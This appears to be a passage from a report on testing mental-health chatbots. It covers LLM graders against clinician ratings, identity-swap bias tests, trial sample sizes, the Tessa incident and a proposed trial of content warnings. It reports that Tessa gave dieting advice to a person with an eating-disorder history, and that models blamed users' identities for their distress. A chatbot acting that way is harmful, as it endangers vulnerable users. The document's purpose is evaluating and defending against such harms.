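Clinicians can't read 32,555 conversations, so a language model usually grades them. Researchers usually check its scores against clinicians' ratings of the same transcripts.

| Study | Measure | Clinicians with one another | Grader with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels and colleagues | Identical answers | 89.4% | 94.2% |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (VERA-MH) | Agreement beyond chance | 0.77 | 0.81 |
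| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Correlation | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The grader's higher scores in every row don't show that it is a better judge than a clinician. In the first two rows, researchers compared it with the clinicians' consensus, which removes individual slips, so it is easier to match than one colleague's opinion. Overall figures can also hide weak spots. K-Bench's grader matched the consensus on only 81.8% of items about exploring domestic violence. In SAFE-Teen, the grader matched the clinicians' majority 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. Chance-corrected agreement on the quality of the replies was 0.66.

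Graders can also be lenient. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an early version of VERA-MH's grader was lenient. If a grader is equally lenient towards two defaults, its scores can still show which is better, but they will make both look safer than they are. Clinicians should therefore regularly re-score a sample that includes many replies the grader passed.

### Survivors as reviewers

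SAMHSA's principle of collaboration implies that survivors should help design the test as well as take it. VERA-MH's developers invited public comment for 60 days, including from people with lived experience. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* describes an eating-disorder chatbot whose developers went further and designed it with people who had recovered. SAFE-Teen used simulated teenagers that no adolescents had checked.

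Survivors can catch faults that clinicians may overlook, such as a sympathetic phrase that grates when repeated. A company can pay them to compare two replies to an invented disclosure, so that nobody has to share their own story, and let them skip any case. A dozen reviewers can find problems but are too few to show how common those problems are. The case for involving survivors rests only on principle, because no study has shown that the replies they prefer do less harm.

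### Differences between groups of users

A simple way to test the principle on cultural, historical and gender issues is to change only how users describe themselves and compare the replies. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took 1,307 social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or distress and added one sentence to the start of each, such as "I'm White", "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm a teacher". Since the rest of the post stayed the same, any consistent difference in the replies had to come from the added sentence.

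On the posts about suicide and self-harm, the six models recognised the risk and offered crisis resources at almost the same rate for marginalized and majority groups, but their explanations of the distress differed between the groups. In one set of posts, Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the distress to the writer's identity in 8.7% of replies to marginalized writers and 0.3% of replies to majority writers. For immigrants the figure was 34%. In response to a post that mentioned worries about rent, one model wrote of "financial worries" when the writer was White and "your immigration status" when the writer was an immigrant. Yet fewer than 3% of the replies to immigrants suggested a service for immigrants.

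If a trauma survivor says that she is Muslim and that her husband hits her, a chatbot that blames her religion has added an invented cause to her account and may lose her trust. Instructions written with a clinician cut such explanations to below 1% of replies, but the models also mentioned identity less overall. That could make them less helpful to people who want a service that knows their community. The aim is therefore not to give every user the same reply, and the chatbot can ask whether a user's background matters to what happened and offer a specialist service without assuming that it does.

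*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gave four families of models the same emotional experiences, attributed to people of different ages, genders and cultures, and found that the models' empathy varied substantially. In its example, replies to a man from an English-speaking culture offered more problem-solving than replies to a woman from a Confucian culture. A company can check for such differences by changing "my husband" to "my wife" in a disclosure of violence, generating several replies to each version, and comparing how often the chatbot expresses belief in the user's account, mentions the police or suggests a shelter.

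Language and dialect need the same test, but Goel and colleagues and K-Bench used only English. Native speakers should write each version, since machine translation may turn a dialect into standard prose. They should also check that any helpline the chatbot suggests can respond in that language. VERA-MH doesn't specify race for its simulated users because the model playing them might act out a stereotype. Adding one sentence about the user's identity to a real post largely avoids that problem, but it only tests how the chatbot responds when users state their identity outright.

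### How many people a trial needs

To learn whether a default changes how people feel, a company has to assign real users to it at random. The number it needs depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 on the bell curve, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. For a difference between two averages:

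people per arm = 2 × 7.85 ÷ *d*²

A small effect of *d* = 0.2 gives 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people in each arm.

Rare harms need far more. If *p* and *q* are the shares of people harmed under the two defaults:

people per arm = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

If a default halves a serious harm, such as suicide attempts, from 0.5% to 0.25% of users, the formula gives about 9,400 people per arm. With only 393 per arm, the company would expect about two cases in the arm without the default and one in the arm with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

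Small trials can therefore miss real effects and rare harms. The three-week companion trial in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found no overall effect on loneliness, but it had only 183 participants. If its arms were equal in size, it could reliably detect only effects of about *d* = 0.4 or more. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, 37% of the 322 people given an app reported an adverse event, compared with 38% of the 209 in the control group, and none of the events was serious. This is reassuring about common problems, but with only 322 app users, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as about 0.9%.

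Many studies do not check carefully for harm. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions*, a review of research with young people, found that only 12 of 37 studies described how they assessed adverse events.

Participants also drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached only 37.1% of them about a year later. At that rate, a trial would need to start with about 1,060 people per arm to finish with 393. If the people who left were those who felt worst, even a large trial could make a harmful default look safe.

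### What happened to Tessa

Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, had better evidence than most chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to Tessa or a waiting list. After three months, those who had used Tessa were less worried about their weight and shape than those on the waiting list (*d* = -0.20), and most of that benefit remained at six months.

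That version of Tessa could send only replies people had written in advance. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a feature that composed new ones. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon told her how to cut calories and lose weight. The National Eating Disorders Association, which offered the chatbot, withdrew it on 30 May, within a day of receiving her screenshots.

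The parties dispute who was at fault. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive said the association's contract covered the change, while the association said nobody had told it about the change. He also said an earlier complaint about advice on "healthy" snacks stemmed from pre-written text, but a psychologist who had led Tessa's development denied that her team wrote that text.

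Scripted replies had caused trouble before. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who, when asked when she had felt best about her body, told Tessa it was when she was underweight. Tessa praised her for recognising a moment of confidence. The developers found such errors by reading 52,129 user comments over six months, which took at most 60 hours in total, and then rewrote the replies.

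The trial's results still hold for the version it tested, but they aren't evidence about the one Maxwell used. Language-model chatbots change more often than Tessa did, and a new model, instruction, classifier or memory feature can alter a default. A company should therefore repeat its simulated conversations after every such change, and keep old failures in the test set so that it notices if they return.

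### Monitoring after release

Some harms appear only once many people use a product. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* collected press reports of suicides and psychotic episodes that families or clinicians linked to chatbots. Such reports can alert a company to a danger, but they can't show how common these harms are or whether the chatbot caused them.

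A company has better information of its own. It can count how often a stop signal fails, how often users complain after a disclosure, and how many never return. Reviewers can read a sample of conversations if the opening notice tells users this may happen. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and no participant needed a call.

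A large company can also test a new default on a random sample of its users before releasing it to everyone. This is probably the only practical way to reach 9,400 people per arm. It is still an experiment on people who may be vulnerable, so it needs their consent and independent ethical review.

### An experiment comparing two defaults

In the earlier comparison of warnings, the choice between briefly describing painful content first and giving a plain answer was close. Neither is likely to cause serious harm, so a company could fairly assign people to either.

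Adult volunteers, at least half of them trauma survivors, would use a chatbot for four weeks to discuss novels and films of their choice. In one arm, before giving an answer with more than a sentence about violence or sexual assault, the chatbot would name the theme, offer a less detailed answer and wait for a reply. In the other arm, it would answer immediately. Both arms would have the same model, stop button and crisis procedure, and neither chatbot would add unrequested graphic detail. The trial should randomize people rather than individual messages, because the effect of repeated warnings is one of the main unknowns.

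The main outcome would be how much distress participants had felt from unwanted memories of the material during the final week. Vague warnings increased such memories in the film experiment described earlier, and a questionnaire at the end of a chat would miss them. The trial would need about 524 people per arm to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2 if a quarter of participants dropped out. Researchers should analyse everyone in the arm they started in, however little they used the chatbot, as *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did with a well-being app for students.

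Secondary outcomes would include anxiety just after the content description, how often people chose the milder answer, whether they felt in control, and how central they considered their trauma to who they are. A grader would check whether the two chatbots behaved differently in a sample of conversations.

Because the consent form has to mention violent themes, participants in both arms receive a general warning. The trial can therefore measure only what repeated descriptions add to that warning. If the two arms have nearly equal results, the plain answer is the better default because it is quicker, unless survivors say beforehand that they value having the choice for its own sake.

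The researchers would also fix the stopping rules before anyone joins.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A participant wants to stop | She leaves at once without giving a reason, and staff offer her a call |
| The software flags a possible crisis | The chatbot follows its crisis procedure, and a clinician reviews the conversation within two hours |
| A participant attempts suicide or needs psychiatric hospital care | Recruitment pauses until an independent panel has judged whether the chatbot contributed |
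| Halfway through, clearly more people in one arm have got worse | The panel ends the trial if chance would produce such a gap less than once in 1,000 times |
| The provider changes the model | Recruitment pauses, and the researchers analyse the two versions separately |

The panel should include survivors as well as clinicians and a statistician. The threshold for stopping the trial at the halfway point is strict because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm, but the panel should be free to stop on weaker evidence if the harm is severe.
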